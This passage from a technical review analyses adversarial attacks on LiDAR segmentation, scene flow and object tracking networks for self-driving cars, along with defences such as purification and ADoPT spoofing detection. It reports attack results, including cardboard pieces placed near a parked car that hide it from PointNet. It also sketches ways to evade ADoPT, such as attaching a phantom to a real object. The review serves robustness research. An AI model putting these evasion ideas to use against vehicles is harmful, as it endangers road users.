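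These drops are relative, and the starting scores were very low. CENet's mean IoU on the clean generated scenes was only 9.2%, so a 46.8% drop took it to 4.9%. The results for common classes are more informative. At *s* = 6, CENet's IoU fell from 42.1% to 5.8% for cars and from 65.7% to 48.2% for road. The per-class results don't include pedestrians or cyclists.

A generated scene also needs a different standard of validity, because it has no original scene to take labels from. By contrast, if an attack moves a point on a car by 2 cm, the point is still on the car and its label is still correct. Bouras and colleagues treat the label map as correct for the attacked scene too, but the largest pixel changes were about 2, which is the full range if the image is scaled from −1 to 1. If these changes erase a car's shape and the network labels the area as road, the network may be right, but its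 prediction is still scored as an error.

FRID can't detect this problem because it compares whole sets of images and doesn't use the labels. By this measure, the attacked scenes at *s* = 3 were even closer to real scans than the clean ones were. A better test would have people label the generated scenes without seeing the map, and score only the pixels where their labels match the map. The network would also need to perform well on the clean generated scenes.

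### Repairing the image before segmentation

Gkillas and colleagues built a defence that tries to remove the attack before LENet sees the image. This is called purification. Given an attacked image *Y*ₙ, it looks for a repaired image *Y*ᵣ that solves

$$\min_{Y_r}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|Y_n-Y_r\|^2 + \lambda R(Y_r) + \mu\|\nabla_h Y_r\|^2$$

The first term keeps the repair close to the input. The second, *R*, penalises images that don't look like normal range images, and the third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The defence runs five fixed rounds instead of solving this from scratch for every scan. Each round makes a small correction, then applies a small denoising network, which learns its part of the repair in training.

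At attack strength ε = 9 on SemanticKITTI, the new purification defence raised LENet's mean IoU from 41.7% to 57.5%, recovering 69% of the loss caused by the attack. Retraining LENet on attacked images gave 53.1%, and ATOP, a much larger purification network, gave 56.1%. On SemanticPOSS, the new defence recovered 57 to 59% of the loss, slightly less than the "over 60%" that Gkillas and colleagues report for all attack strengths.

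The defence has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million for LENet and 5 million for ATOP. Its effect on accuracy in normal driving is unknown, because the results don't include clean scans passed through it.

Gkillas and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Their PGD attack used only LENet's gradients, and the defence then cleaned up the perturbed input. Since all five rounds of the defence are differentiable, an attacker could compute gradients through the defence and LENet together with little extra computation.

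They also tested the defence on data from a research vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR, but the attack was still digital. The data had no human labels, so they used LENet's predictions on the clean scans as the correct answers, which makes the clean score 100% by definition. At ε = 2, the attack reduced the score to 36.1% and purification raised it to 43.7%, recovering only 12% of the loss. LENet had been trained on data from a different sensor, and the defence was much less effective on this data than on the benchmarks.

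### Point and voxel networks

Mahima and colleagues used 500 scans from SemanticKITTI's validation sequence to attack six networks that don't use range images. The table shows the share of its clean mean IoU that each network kept at the strongest attack settings.

| Network | Input | PGD, ε = 0.09 (%) | 9% of points added (%) | 9% of points removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Points | 60.0 | 80.9 | 60.9 |
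| PointNet++ | Points | 47.7 | 93.6 | 72.6 |
| MinkUnet | Voxels | 39.8 | 91.9 | 80.1 |
| PolarNet | Voxels | 45.4 | 89.3 | 62.3 |
| Cylinder3D | Voxels | 29.2 | 72.7 | 66.3 |
| SPVCNN | Points and voxels | 44.0 | 89.9 | 78.5 |

The point networks look more robust to PGD, perhaps partly because their software rescales the coordinates first, which Mahima and colleagues say reduces the effect of a shift. The voxel networks can do worse than the table shows. Shifts optimised on PointNet++ left MinkUnet with 26% of its clean score, compared with 39.8% for shifts optimised on MinkUnet itself.

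Ordinary gradients don't capture how moving a point can change which voxels are occupied. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021) replaces the sudden switch between empty and occupied with a smooth function, so the attack can account for these changes. The table gives Cylinder3D's mean IoU on SemanticKITTI, which was 66.9% before the attack.

| Largest shift along each axis | Random shifts (%) | Ordinary gradient (%) | Gradient with smooth occupancy (%) |
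|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 64.7 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| 2 cm | 50.5 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| 5 cm | 18.7 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| 10 cm | 8.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

The random control is essential because the optimisation causes nearly all the damage at 1 cm, while at 10 cm random shifts alone remove most of the score. Flat ground is particularly sensitive. Random shifts of 2 cm lowered the IoU from 94.6% to 51.6% for road, but only from 97.1% to 95.3% for cars. Mahima and colleagues also found road, sidewalk and terrain to be among the classes most vulnerable to moved points.

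The two studies got different results for how fragile Cylinder3D is. It kept 81% of its clean score under the strongest attack by Mahima and colleagues at ε = 0.01, but only 47% under the smooth-occupancy attack at 1 cm. Mahima and colleagues don't give a unit for ε, and their attack also penalises how far points move, which would weaken it.

Tests of natural corruption have used other networks. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), the point network KPConv had the lowest corruption error on SemanticKITTI-C. Mahima and colleagues did not attack KPConv, so this result can't be compared with theirs.

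### Pedestrians and cyclists

Two of the digital tests give separate results for people and bicycles. One uses the smooth-occupancy attack on Cylinder3D, with shifts of up to 2 cm. The other attacks LENet using PGD on the range image, with ε = 6.

| Network and dataset | Class | Clean IoU (%) | Random shifts (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder3D, SemanticKITTI | Person | 76.5 | 54.2 | 20.7 |
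| Cylinder3D, SemanticKITTI | Bicyclist | 92.2 | 63.6 | 13.7 |
| Cylinder3D, SemanticKITTI | Bicycle | 54.5 | 41.0 | 16.5 |
| Cylinder3D, SemanticKITTI | Car | 97.1 | 95.3 | 75.4 |
| LENet, SemanticPOSS | Person | 76.5 | Not given | 67.1 |
| LENet, SemanticPOSS | Rider | 27.1 | Not given | 11.1 |
| LENet, SemanticPOSS | Bike | 55.0 | Not given | 49.6 |
| LENet, SemanticPOSS | Car | 78.7 | Not given | 41.7 |

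Cylinder3D lost most of its ability to label people and cyclists but still labelled cars fairly well. LENet's performance dropped much more on cars than on people. The tests differ in network, dataset and type of change, so they don't show that one class is generally safer than another. Purification raised LENet's IoU to 74.3% for people, 20.4% for riders and 54.7% for cars. Retraining did better on cars, reaching 67.1%.

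### Physical attacks

In 2020, Sun and colleagues found that laser spoofing with few points did not fool the segmentation network in their defence, SVF. The network assigned false points that had fooled the Apollo detector an average vehicle confidence below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. The average stayed below 0.2 even when the attack targeted the network directly.

Ordinary objects worked better. In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for places where small objects would make a network mislabel a nearby car or the road. During the search, each object is a cluster of points whose shape keeps changing at random, so the result depends on the object's location and hardly on its shape. *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2021) describes this as the only earlier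 attack on the task.

Zhu and colleagues first added five such clusters to recorded SemanticKITTI scenes, with access only to the networks' outputs. They define success as the share of target points that receive the attacker's chosen label. The success rate for hiding vehicles was 82% on PointNet, 77% on the range-image network SqueezeSeg, 72% on Cylinder3D, 69% on PointNet++ and 62% on PointASNL, another point network. For changing road to another class, it was 58 to 78%. When the same positions had to work over 30 scans instead of 5, success against PointNet fell from 83% to 55% for vehicles and from 78% to 36% for road.

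They then placed three pieces of cardboard near a parked car and drove a LiDAR towards the car, from 20 metres away to 5. PointNet mislabelled an average of 97.7% of the car's points. The car disappeared completely in 44 of 47 scans taken from beyond 10 metres, and in 12 of 23 taken from closer. Road signs and a billboard in the same places worked almost as well as cardboard. The success rate fell to 72.3% when another car drove past.

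Scans taken during a single approach are not independent trials. Zhu and colleagues used only PointNet in these road tests, running it separately on blocks 15 metres across. They tested range-image and voxel networks only by adding clusters to recordings.

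## Testing scene flow, the motion of each point

Scene flow estimation takes two consecutive scans and gives every point in the first one a 3D vector, which shows how far that bit of surface moves before the second. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *HPLFlowNet*, describe optical flow, the motion of pixels in a camera image, as the projection of scene flow onto the image. If *P*_t is the first scan, *f*(*p*) the true motion of a point *p* and *f̂*(*p*) the network's estimate, the end-point error is the average distance between the two vectors:

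$$\text{EPE} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}\big\|\hat f(p)-f(p)\big\|_2$$

A LiDAR rarely hits exactly the same spot twice, so the network can't simply pair up points from one scan to the next and has to infer each point's motion from the shapes around it.

At ten scans a second, an end-point error of 0.1 metres corresponds to a speed error of 1 m/s. That matters little for a car at 15 m/s, which moves 1.5 metres between scans, but a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves only 0.14 metres. Most points in a street scene also belong to stationary things, so the average error can be low even when the network misses every pedestrian's motion. For this reason, Li and colleagues mainly report the error on moving objects divided by their speed, which gives the share of the motion that the network missed.

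*Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds* lists video analysis, action recognition and navigation among the uses of scene flow. In navigation, the flow vectors show which surfaces are moving towards the vehicle's path, even on objects that the detector has no class for. Gu and colleagues add that scene flow can improve SLAM. In action recognition, the motion of arms and legs can distinguish actions that look alike in a single frame. *A Global Adversarial Attack on Scene Flow* (Hasenbalg, 2023) gives the example of tracking football players in video. *RVLoss* (Wang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) names more specific uses in driving, such as discovering objects without labels and aligning the features of successive scans. Tests of the attacks below measure only the error in the flow, so they don't show whether a wrong vector would make a vehicle brake or a recognizer misclassify an action.

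### Moving the points of the first scan

An early test of this task came from Oskouie, Moin and Kasaei, in *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds*. They adapted FGSM and PGD by using the end-point error itself as the loss and moving the points of the first scan:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \text{EPE}\big(f,\ \hat f(P_t+\delta,\,P_{t+1})\big)$$

The attacks targeted three networks, with a perturbation limit of ε = 2 and ten steps for PGD. Some attacks could move points along only one axis. The table gives the end-point errors.

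| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM, all axes | PGD, one axis | PGD, all axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | HPLFlowNet | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.142–0.169 | 0.203 |
| KITTI | FLOT | 0.110 | 3.159 | 1.693–1.870 | 3.821 |
| KITTI | FlowNet3D | 0.299 | 2.932 | 1.690–2.020 | 3.141 |
| FlyingThings3D | HPLFlowNet | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.090–0.133 | 0.147 |
| FlyingThings3D | FLOT | 0.156 | 2.680 | 1.673–1.808 | 3.136 |
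| FlyingThings3D | FlowNet3D | 0.155 | 2.555 | 1.479–1.683 | 2.341 |

The abstract reports "up to 33.7 relative degradation", which is easy to misread as a percentage. It is a multiple, and it comes from FLOT on KITTI:

$$\frac{3.821-0.110}{0.110}\approx 33.7$$

The error therefore grew by about 3,370%. This figure is so high in large part because FLOT's clean error was low. FlowNet3D's error on KITTI ended up almost as large, at 3.141, but it grew by only about 950% because it started at 0.299. That starting error is suspicious, because Puy and colleagues measured 0.173 for FlowNet3D on KITTI in *FLOT*.

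Oskouie and colleagues describe PGD as the stronger attack, and it usually was, but on FlyingThings3D one step of FGSM did more damage to FlowNet3D than ten steps of PGD. The PGD result there therefore understates what an attacker with the same limit could achieve.

The usual KITTI point clouds for this task also leave out the road surface and everything more than 35 metres away. Gu and colleagues found that HPLFlowNet's clean error doubled to 0.237 when they kept the ground, so results on these clouds are weak evidence of how well a model estimates flow on a full scan.

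### How much of the damage comes from noise

Oskouie and colleagues also moved the points at random, within the same limit. In their results, this noticeably changed the error for two of the three networks, although they write that it had no noticeable effect.

| Network, KITTI | Clean | Random shifts | PGD, all axes | Share of PGD's increase that noise alone produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLFlowNet | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.203 | 2% |
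| FLOT | 0.110 | 2.377 | 3.821 | 61% |
| FlowNet3D | 0.292 | 2.378 | 3.141 | 73% |

For FLOT, noise raises the error by 2.377 − 0.110 = 2.267, and PGD raises it by 3.711. Dividing the first by the second gives 61%. Only the remaining 39% can count as evidence that the network has a weakness which gradients help an attacker find. (FlowNet3D's clean error is 0.292 in the noise test and 0.299 in the PGD test, so its share is slightly less exact.)

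The noise also left FLOT and FlowNet3D with almost identical errors, 2.377 and 2.378, although they are very different networks. This suggests that these errors mostly reflect how far the points moved.

Oskouie and colleagues give no unit for the limit of 2, but other evidence suggests metres. Gu and colleagues give their errors in metres, and *FLOT* searches for matching points within 10 metres. Without an attack, the errors that Oskouie and colleagues report for FLOT and FlowNet3D match the published ones, which they wouldn't if the scenes had been rescaled. The errors under attack also fit, rising to between 1.4 and 2.0 when the attack moved points by up to 2 along one axis.

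The limit also applies to each axis separately, so a point can move up to 2√3 ≈ 3.46 metres in a straight line. That could carry it from one side of a car to beyond the other. Shifts of this size would scatter a car's points until no one could recognise it, although Oskouie and colleagues say their attack deceives networks without affecting human predictions.

That makes HPLFlowNet's result hard to believe. If the points of the first scan had moved by metres at random, no network could estimate their original motion to within 12 cm. Oskouie and colleagues suggest that HPLFlowNet is robust because it compares the two scans at several scales, but its input format could also explain the result. For each point, the network takes a position, which determines where the point goes in an internal grid, and a separate set of values to process there. Gu and colleagues used the coordinates for both,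 so an attack that changed only the values would have left the geometry intact. Rebuilding the grid from the shifted points and running the attack again would show whether this happened.

### A shifted point has a different true motion

In *FlowCraft*, Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that Oskouie and colleagues compared the output with the original correct answer, even though moving a point in the first scan changes that answer.

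For example, a point on the back of a car might be 10 metres ahead of the sensor in the first scan and 11 metres ahead in the second, after the car has driven forward, so its true motion is 1 metre. If an attacker moves the point in the first scan to 10.4 metres, a network that still matches it to the right spot will output 0.6 metres, the distance from the shifted point to its destination. A tester who compares this output with the original motion of 1 metre will record an error of 0.4 metres, although the network matched the point correctly. A network that output 1 metre would get a perfect score for sending the point to 11.4 metres, where there is nothing.

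If the attacker instead leaves the first scan unchanged and moves the point in the second scan from 11 to 11.4 metres, the car has still moved only 1 metre. A network that follows the false point outputs 1.4 metres, which this time is a real error of 0.4 metres.

FLOT is particularly prone to the first problem because of how it works. It gives each point *q*_j in the second scan a weight *w*_ij for how well it matches point *p*_i in the first. Its initial estimate is the weighted average position minus the starting position:

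$$\tilde f_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j - p_i, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

If the attacker moves *p*_i by δ and the matches stay the same, the estimate changes by exactly −δ. FLOT then refines the estimate with a small network, but there is no reason to expect this step to undo a correct change.

A network that handled every shifted point perfectly could therefore score an error of 2 metres under a single-axis attack and 3.46 metres under an attack on all axes. Subtracting these values from the measured errors gives a lower bound on the real damage. For FLOT on KITTI, the bound is 3.821 − 3.464, or about 0.36 metres, which is about three times its clean error. For FlowNet3D's worst single-axis result, it is 0.02 metres. Every other PGD and FGSM error in the table is smaller than the largest permitted shift, so the change in the correct answer could account for all of it. The networks probably did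 get worse, because such shifts badly distort a scene, but showing that requires scoring them against the corrected motion.

### Colour attacks and networks that use images

The objection doesn't apply to the other half of the 2024 test, because changing a point's colour doesn't change its true motion. In that half, Oskouie and colleagues altered only colours, by up to 10/256 of the full range, and compared two scene flow networks with two optical flow networks on KITTI. They used relative increases in error because absolute errors aren't comparable between images and point clouds.

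| Network | Input | Clean error | Random colours | PGD, all colours | Relative increase under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Images | 5.030 | 5.305 | 37.098 | 6.4 |
| FlowNet | Images | 7.789 | 11.332 | 334.929 | 42.0 |
| RAFT-3D | Images with depth | 11.158 | 11.174 | 11.986 | 0.07 |
| FlowNet3D | Points with colour | 0.292 | 0.965 | 1.358 | 3.7 |

The paper's abstract describes the optical flow networks as more vulnerable, but its conclusion says the scene flow networks are. The numbers support the abstract. The quality of the evidence also clearly differs, because random colours account for about 1% of the increase in error for the two image networks and 63% for FlowNet3D. Most of FlowNet3D's increase therefore again needed no optimisation.

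RAFT-3D may have seemed robust because the attack left its depth input unchanged. A year earlier, Hasenbalg had attacked the same network by changing the images, the depth or both to push the estimated motion towards zero. The attack succeeded with invisible or barely visible changes, and Hasenbalg concluded that RAFT-3D has the same weaknesses as optical flow networks. Resisting an attack on one input is therefore weak evidence that a network with two inputs is robust.

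Work on image-based motion estimation uses more realistic changes. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) turns simulated snow, rain and fog into attacks. Its snowflakes disappear behind objects and fall consistently from one frame to the next. *RobustSpring* (2025) applies 20 kinds of natural corruption, including noise, blur and weather, that are consistent over time and between the two cameras. Both change camera images, so neither tests flow from LiDAR points.

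Attacks on LiDAR scene flow haven't accounted for consistency over time. In a moving vehicle, the second scan of one pair is also the first scan of the next pair. An attacker who alters that scan to distort one flow estimate therefore also changes the starting points for the next estimate. Tests on separate pairs don't measure this effect.

### Attacking the second scan

FlowCraft is the attack that Mahima and colleagues built to avoid the scoring problem. It moves only points in the second scan, and only those on vehicles and people. Instead of setting a fixed limit, it makes the attacker pay for changing the cloud's shape:

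$$\min_{P'_{t+1}}\ -\text{EPE}\big(f,\ \hat f(P_t,P'_{t+1})\big) + 0.5\; CD(P_{t+1},P'_{t+1})$$

*CD* is the Chamfer distance. The attack takes 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The error covers every point in the first scan in the "global" version, but only points on vehicles and people in the "local" version.

Attacks on optical flow often force the network to predict a chosen answer, such as zero motion or reversed motion, but Mahima and colleagues decided against this. Changing a pixel's colour doesn't move it, whereas forcing a chosen answer from a LiDAR network could require moving points a long way. For example, to make a car that moves 1.5 metres between scans appear stationary, an attacker might have to move its points back by about 1.5 metres.

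They attacked DeFlow, a network trained on Argoverse 2, using 23,547 scans from that dataset and 4,040 from Waymo. For comparison, they ran PGD with a limit of 0.5, also on the second scan. The table shows the error each attack added, as a multiple of the clean error on vehicles and people. The PGD rows use the local version. CosPGD, a variant that puts more weight on points where the estimate is still accurate, gave almost the same results as PGD.

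| Dataset | Attack | All target points | Moving | Standing | Added error per unit of Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | PGD | 2.16 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | FlowCraft, global | 2.46 | 1.91 | 2.79 | 15.6 |
| Argoverse 2 | FlowCraft, local | 2.91 | 2.26 | 3.55 | 10.8 |
| Waymo | PGD | 1.15 | 0.68 | 2.44 | 4.4 |
| Waymo | FlowCraft, global | 1.43 | 0.82 | 2.99 | 16.8 |
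| Waymo | FlowCraft, local | 1.79 | 1.06 | 3.70 | 11.6 |

The 2.9 in the abstract is again the increase as a multiple of the clean error, so the error rose to 3.9 times its clean value. The abstract's other figure, 5.5 per unit of Chamfer distance, is the difference between FlowCraft's 10.8 and PGD's 5.3.

Dividing the added error by the last column gives a rough idea of how much error each attack caused relative to how much it changed the cloud. On Argoverse 2, the local version of FlowCraft caused a third more error than PGD with about a third less Chamfer distance. The global version caused slightly more error than PGD with about 60% less Chamfer distance. This is good evidence that FlowCraft uses its changes more efficiently, but FlowCraft minimises Chamfer distance and PGD does not, so the measure favours FlowCraft. The results also don't include the largest distance that any point moved.

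How serious these errors are on the road depends on their absolute size, not just the relative increase. Li and colleagues report that DeFlow's clean error on the Argoverse 2 test set is 7.3 cm for moving objects and 2.5 cm for stationary ones. If its clean errors were similar in the attack test, the local version of FlowCraft would raise them to about 24 cm and 11 cm. At ten scans a second, DeFlow would misjudge a moving object's velocity by about 2.4 m/s, and a parked car would appear to move at about 1.1 m/s, a slow walking pace. Mahima and colleagues count a point as moving if it shifts by at least 5 cm relative to its surroundings, so many parked cars could cross that threshold.

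DeFlow had not been trained on Waymo, so its error there was probably higher before the attack, and the same added error then produces a smaller multiple. The smaller multiples on Waymo therefore don't necessarily mean that the attack was weaker there.

This test has no random control, and the results for FLOT and FlowNet3D make that the first thing to add. The attacks are also only digital, and Mahima and colleagues leave physical versions to future work.

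### Transfer to methods without training

Mahima and colleagues then ran the scans they had altered for DeFlow through five other methods. Three are trained networks with the same architecture but different training labels. FastFlow3D learned from human labels, ZeroFlow from the estimates of a slower flow method, and ICP Flow + FNN from the estimates of a method that assumes every object moves rigidly.

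The remaining two, NSFP and FastNSF, have no pretrained weights. For each pair of scans, NSFP fits a new small network so that the first scan, moved by the estimated flow, lies as close as possible to the second. FastNSF does the same but measures closeness with a faster method. The table again shows the error added by the global versions of the attacks as a multiple of the clean error.

| Method | Argoverse 2, PGD | Argoverse 2, FlowCraft | Waymo, PGD | Waymo, FlowCraft |
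|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFlow (attacked directly) | 2.14 | 2.46 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| FastFlow3D | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| ZeroFlow | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| ICP Flow + FNN | 2.77 | 3.05 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| NSFP | 2.58 | 0.72 | Not given | Not given |
| FastNSF | 1.61 | 0.35 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

Mahima and colleagues conclude that methods optimised at run time show "strong adversarial robustness", but their own PGD results contradict this. On Argoverse 2, the PGD shifts were designed to attack the DeFlow network, yet they hurt NSFP, which is optimised at run time, more. For stationary objects, NSFP's error grew by 5.8 times its clean value.

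Only FlowCraft transferred poorly to NSFP and FastNSF. It penalises Chamfer distance between the altered scan and the original, and NSFP uses the same distance to fit the motion, so the penalty limits the changes that would mislead NSFP. PGD has no such penalty. Having no trained weights also doesn't protect these methods from false points, because they fit the motion to whatever the second scan contains. The test included no attack optimised directly against either method, so the results are a lower limit on what such an attack could do.

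The three trained networks responded very differently, even though they share an architecture. Mahima and colleagues suspect that ICP Flow + FNN is fragile because it was trained on labels that assume rigid motion. A low clean error could also inflate the factor by which its error grew, but that can't be the whole explanation. On Argoverse 2, its ability to separate moving from stationary points also fell by about a quarter under FlowCraft, compared with less than a tenth for FastFlow3D. Training labels may therefore matter as much as architecture, so a result from attacking one version of a network may not hold for another.

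### Using scene flow to detect spoofing

Scene flow can also help defend a vehicle. A real car moves consistently from scan to scan, but a spoofed object that appears suddenly doesn't fit the earlier motion. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect spoofed objects. It estimates the flow between recent scans and uses it to move the points of ten earlier scans to where they should be now. It then adds the new scan and groups nearby points into clusters. It accepts clusters that contain points from earlier scans and raises an alarm for any cluster made up only of new points.

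False points can disturb the flow estimate that the check depends on. Cho and colleagues found that a fake car attracted points from real objects nearby, because the estimate tries to match everything in one scan to something in the next. They therefore added a penalty for points in the same cluster that move differently:

$$L = CD(P_t+\hat f,\ P_{t+1}) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}\|\hat f_i-\hat f_j\|^2$$

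where *N* is the number of clustered points. They optimise this at run time with a small network, much as NSFP does.

They tested it on nuScenes against dense phantoms of up to 200 points and sparse ones of up to 64. The table compares it with CARLO and with 3D-TC2, which checks whether a detector's boxes move consistently. The two rows for 3D-TC2 use different detectors.

| Defence | Dense pedestrians caught (%) | Dense cyclists caught (%) | Dense cars caught (%) | Sparse cars caught (%) | False alarms, dense test (%) | False alarms, sparse test (%) |
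|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADoPT | 95.2 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 85.4 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| 3D-TC2, PointPillars | 56.9 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 53.5 | 20.7 | 16.6 |
| 3D-TC2, SECOND | 47.5 | 45.8 | 98.3 | 84.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| CARLO | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 54.4 | 47.2 | 47.9 |

ADoPT's advantage is largest for pedestrians, probably because it doesn't depend on a detector to draw a box around a small object. CARLO did little better than guessing here. It raised alarms on 47% of clean scans and 48% of scans with a dense phantom car.

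ADoPT is still far from usable in a vehicle. If it checked ten scans a second, its 4.5% false alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds. Cho and colleagues also chose different clustering thresholds for dense and sparse phantoms, but a vehicle can't predict which kind it will encounter. Processing takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. Merging more points could reduce this to 0.7 seconds, but would lower detection accuracy by about 13%.

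None of the tested attacks targets the flow estimate itself. They all inject a fake object into a single scan, and any damage to the flow is a side effect. An attacker who knew the design could instead try to shift real points so that the estimated flow carries points from earlier scans onto the fake object. The fake object's cluster would then have a history, and the system would accept it. The damage PGD did to NSFP makes this plausible, although the added penalty might make it harder.

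A phantom that lasts for many scans is a simpler threat. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting each phantom as soon as the system detects it, before it enters the history of earlier scans. But the system misses about 15% of sparse cars. When it misses a phantom, the false points enter the history and can make the same phantom look legitimate in the next scan. An attacker can also avoid detection by placing a phantom right beside a real object, because the two merge into one cluster. Cho and colleagues regard this as fairly harmless since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway, but a phantom attached to a parked car could make the car appear to extend into the vehicle's lane.

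### The newest flow models

Accuracy on unaltered scans has improved quickly since these tests. On the Argoverse 2 test set, Li and colleagues list an error on moving objects of 7.3 cm for DeFlow and 4.3 cm for the newer ΔFlow. Argoverse's *AV2 2026 Scene Flow Challenge Announcement* (2026) extends the evaluation to 70 metres and to several datasets, but still tests accuracy only on unaltered scans. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, released in October 2026, attacks detection and segmentation but does not test scene flow. Nobody appears to have published an attack on ΔFlow or the other flow models of 2025 and 2026.

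The results for DeFlow may not carry over to some newer models, which use more than two scans. In these models, clean earlier scans might limit the damage from one altered scan, as they did for detectors under removal attacks. An attack that alters several scans could then be more harmful than a test on single pairs of scans suggests.

Wang and colleagues train networks to give all the points on an object the same motion. In their method, the points in a cluster vote for a few likely motions, then vote again on which fits best. This voting takes place only during training, so it can't outvote a few altered points at run time. VoteFlow, an earlier network, keeps a voting step when it runs, so comparing the two under the same attack would show whether voting protects the estimate.

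Newer models would also make it possible to test properly how attacks affect estimates of pedestrian motion. DeFlow misses about half of pedestrian motion on Argoverse 2 even without an attack, and FlowCraft's results combine pedestrians with vehicles. ΔFlow misses only 15% on that dataset, so an attack could degrade its estimates much more, but it still misses 41% on Waymo.

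## Testing tracking, trajectory prediction and the vehicle's response

A detector may miss a car in one scan or place its box half a metre to the side. Such an error matters only if it gets through tracking and trajectory prediction and changes how the vehicle brakes or steers.

### What an attack on a tracker must achieve

Single-object tracking follows one object, starting from a box supplied in the first scan. *Frequency-Domain Importance-Based Attack for 3D Point Cloud Object Tracking* (2025) describes the usual design. The tracker keeps the points in the first box as a template. In each new scan, it cuts out a search area around its previous box, compares the area with the template, proposes several boxes and outputs the one with the highest score. An attacker can succeed by making a badly placed box score higher than a good one, without hiding the object. Errors can also build up, since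 a box that drifts far enough leaves the object outside the next search area.

Multi-object tracking links the boxes that a detector reports in successive scans. In the version that Damanaki, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) use in *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking*, a Kalman filter assumes that each object keeps its speed and predicts its next box. The tracker pairs predicted and detected boxes by their overlap, then corrects each prediction:

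$$\hat x = \bar x + K(z - H\bar x)$$

Here *x̄* is the predicted state (position, heading, size and speed), *z* is the detected box, and *H* selects the parts of the state that a box can measure. The gain *K* sets how much weight the tracker gives to the detection. If the gain for position is 0.5, a box that appears 60 cm too far left moves the track by 30 cm. The same error can also make the tracker estimate a sideways speed for a parked car.

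With Damanaki and colleagues' settings, the tracker confirms an object after matches in three consecutive scans and deletes it after two consecutive misses. At ten scans a second, a phantom must appear and move plausibly for about 0.3 seconds to be confirmed, while the tracker can drop a real car after 0.2 seconds of missed detections. An attacker can also shift a car's detected box so far that it no longer overlaps the tracker's predicted box. The tracker then treats the car as a new object and loses its speed history.

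### Attacks on single-object trackers

*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, covering attacks on four trackers on KITTI and nuScenes. P2B, BAT and STNet match a template, while M2Track estimates how far the object moved between two scans. The usual scores are "success", which averages over IoU thresholds, and "precision", which measures how close the predicted box's centre is to the true one. Both scores measure the tracker's performance, so a strong attack lowers them.

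Their black-box method, TAPG, builds altered scans using P2B and then tries them on the other trackers. It moves only points inside the predicted box. At each step, it also uses a random mask *G* to split the change δ into two parts, and optimises the whole change and both parts together:

$$\min_\delta\; CD(P,P+\delta)+\lambda\big[\ell(P+\delta)+\ell(P+G\odot\delta)+\ell(P+(1-G)\odot\delta)\big]$$

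*CD* is the Chamfer distance, and ℓ falls as P2B gives higher scores to wrong boxes. If each part alone nearly fools P2B, the whole change should have some margin left to fool a different tracker.

The table gives success on KITTI. TAN is an earlier attack that trains a network to generate the altered points. TAPG was built on the P2B tracker, so its results on P2B are not black-box results.

| Object | Tracker | Clean | Random shifts | PGD, full access | TAN | TAPG |
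|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | P2B | 56.8 | 51.5 | 20.4 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| Car | BAT | 63.3 | 58.7 | 43.1 | 37.7 | 53.3 |
| Car | STNet | 67.3 | 65.2 | 21.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 |
| Car | M2Track | 67.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 53.6 |
| Pedestrian | P2B | 30.6 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Pedestrian | BAT | 41.3 | 40.0 | 14.7 | 11.6 | 33.2 |
| Pedestrian | STNet | 46.9 | 40.7 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 38.0 |
| Pedestrian | M2Track | 58.9 | 58.4 | 4.7 | 18.3 | 52.5 |

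Under PGD and TAN, every tracker lost a larger share of its success on pedestrians than on cars. Pedestrians' smaller size may be part of the reason. Moving a box 30 cm sideways lowers the IoU to 0.33 for a pedestrian 60 cm wide, but only to 0.71 for a car 1.8 metres wide.

PGD with full access to BAT did less damage than PGD transferred from another tracker. When Tian and colleagues computed the PGD changes on P2B and applied them to BAT, BAT's success on cars fell to 37.0, compared with 43.1 under direct attack, so the direct attack overstates BAT's robustness.

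The random shifts are also a poor control for PGD because they were much smaller. In the transfer test, the largest distance between an altered point and its nearest original point was about 0.6 for PGD, 0.2 for TAPG and 0.09 for the random shifts, presumably in metres. TAN tended to move the whole object, so even a tracker that correctly followed the moved points would score lower on success. That error still matters for the vehicle, because the real car isn't where the tracker places it, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness in the network.

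On nuScenes, TAPG reduced tracking success on cars little more than random shifts did. Against STNet it was slightly less effective, leaving success at 39.6 compared with 39.1 for random shifts. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sparser nuScenes scans produce more tolerant trackers. That can't be true of every tracker design, because PGD still cut M2Track's success on cars from 57.2 to 12.5.

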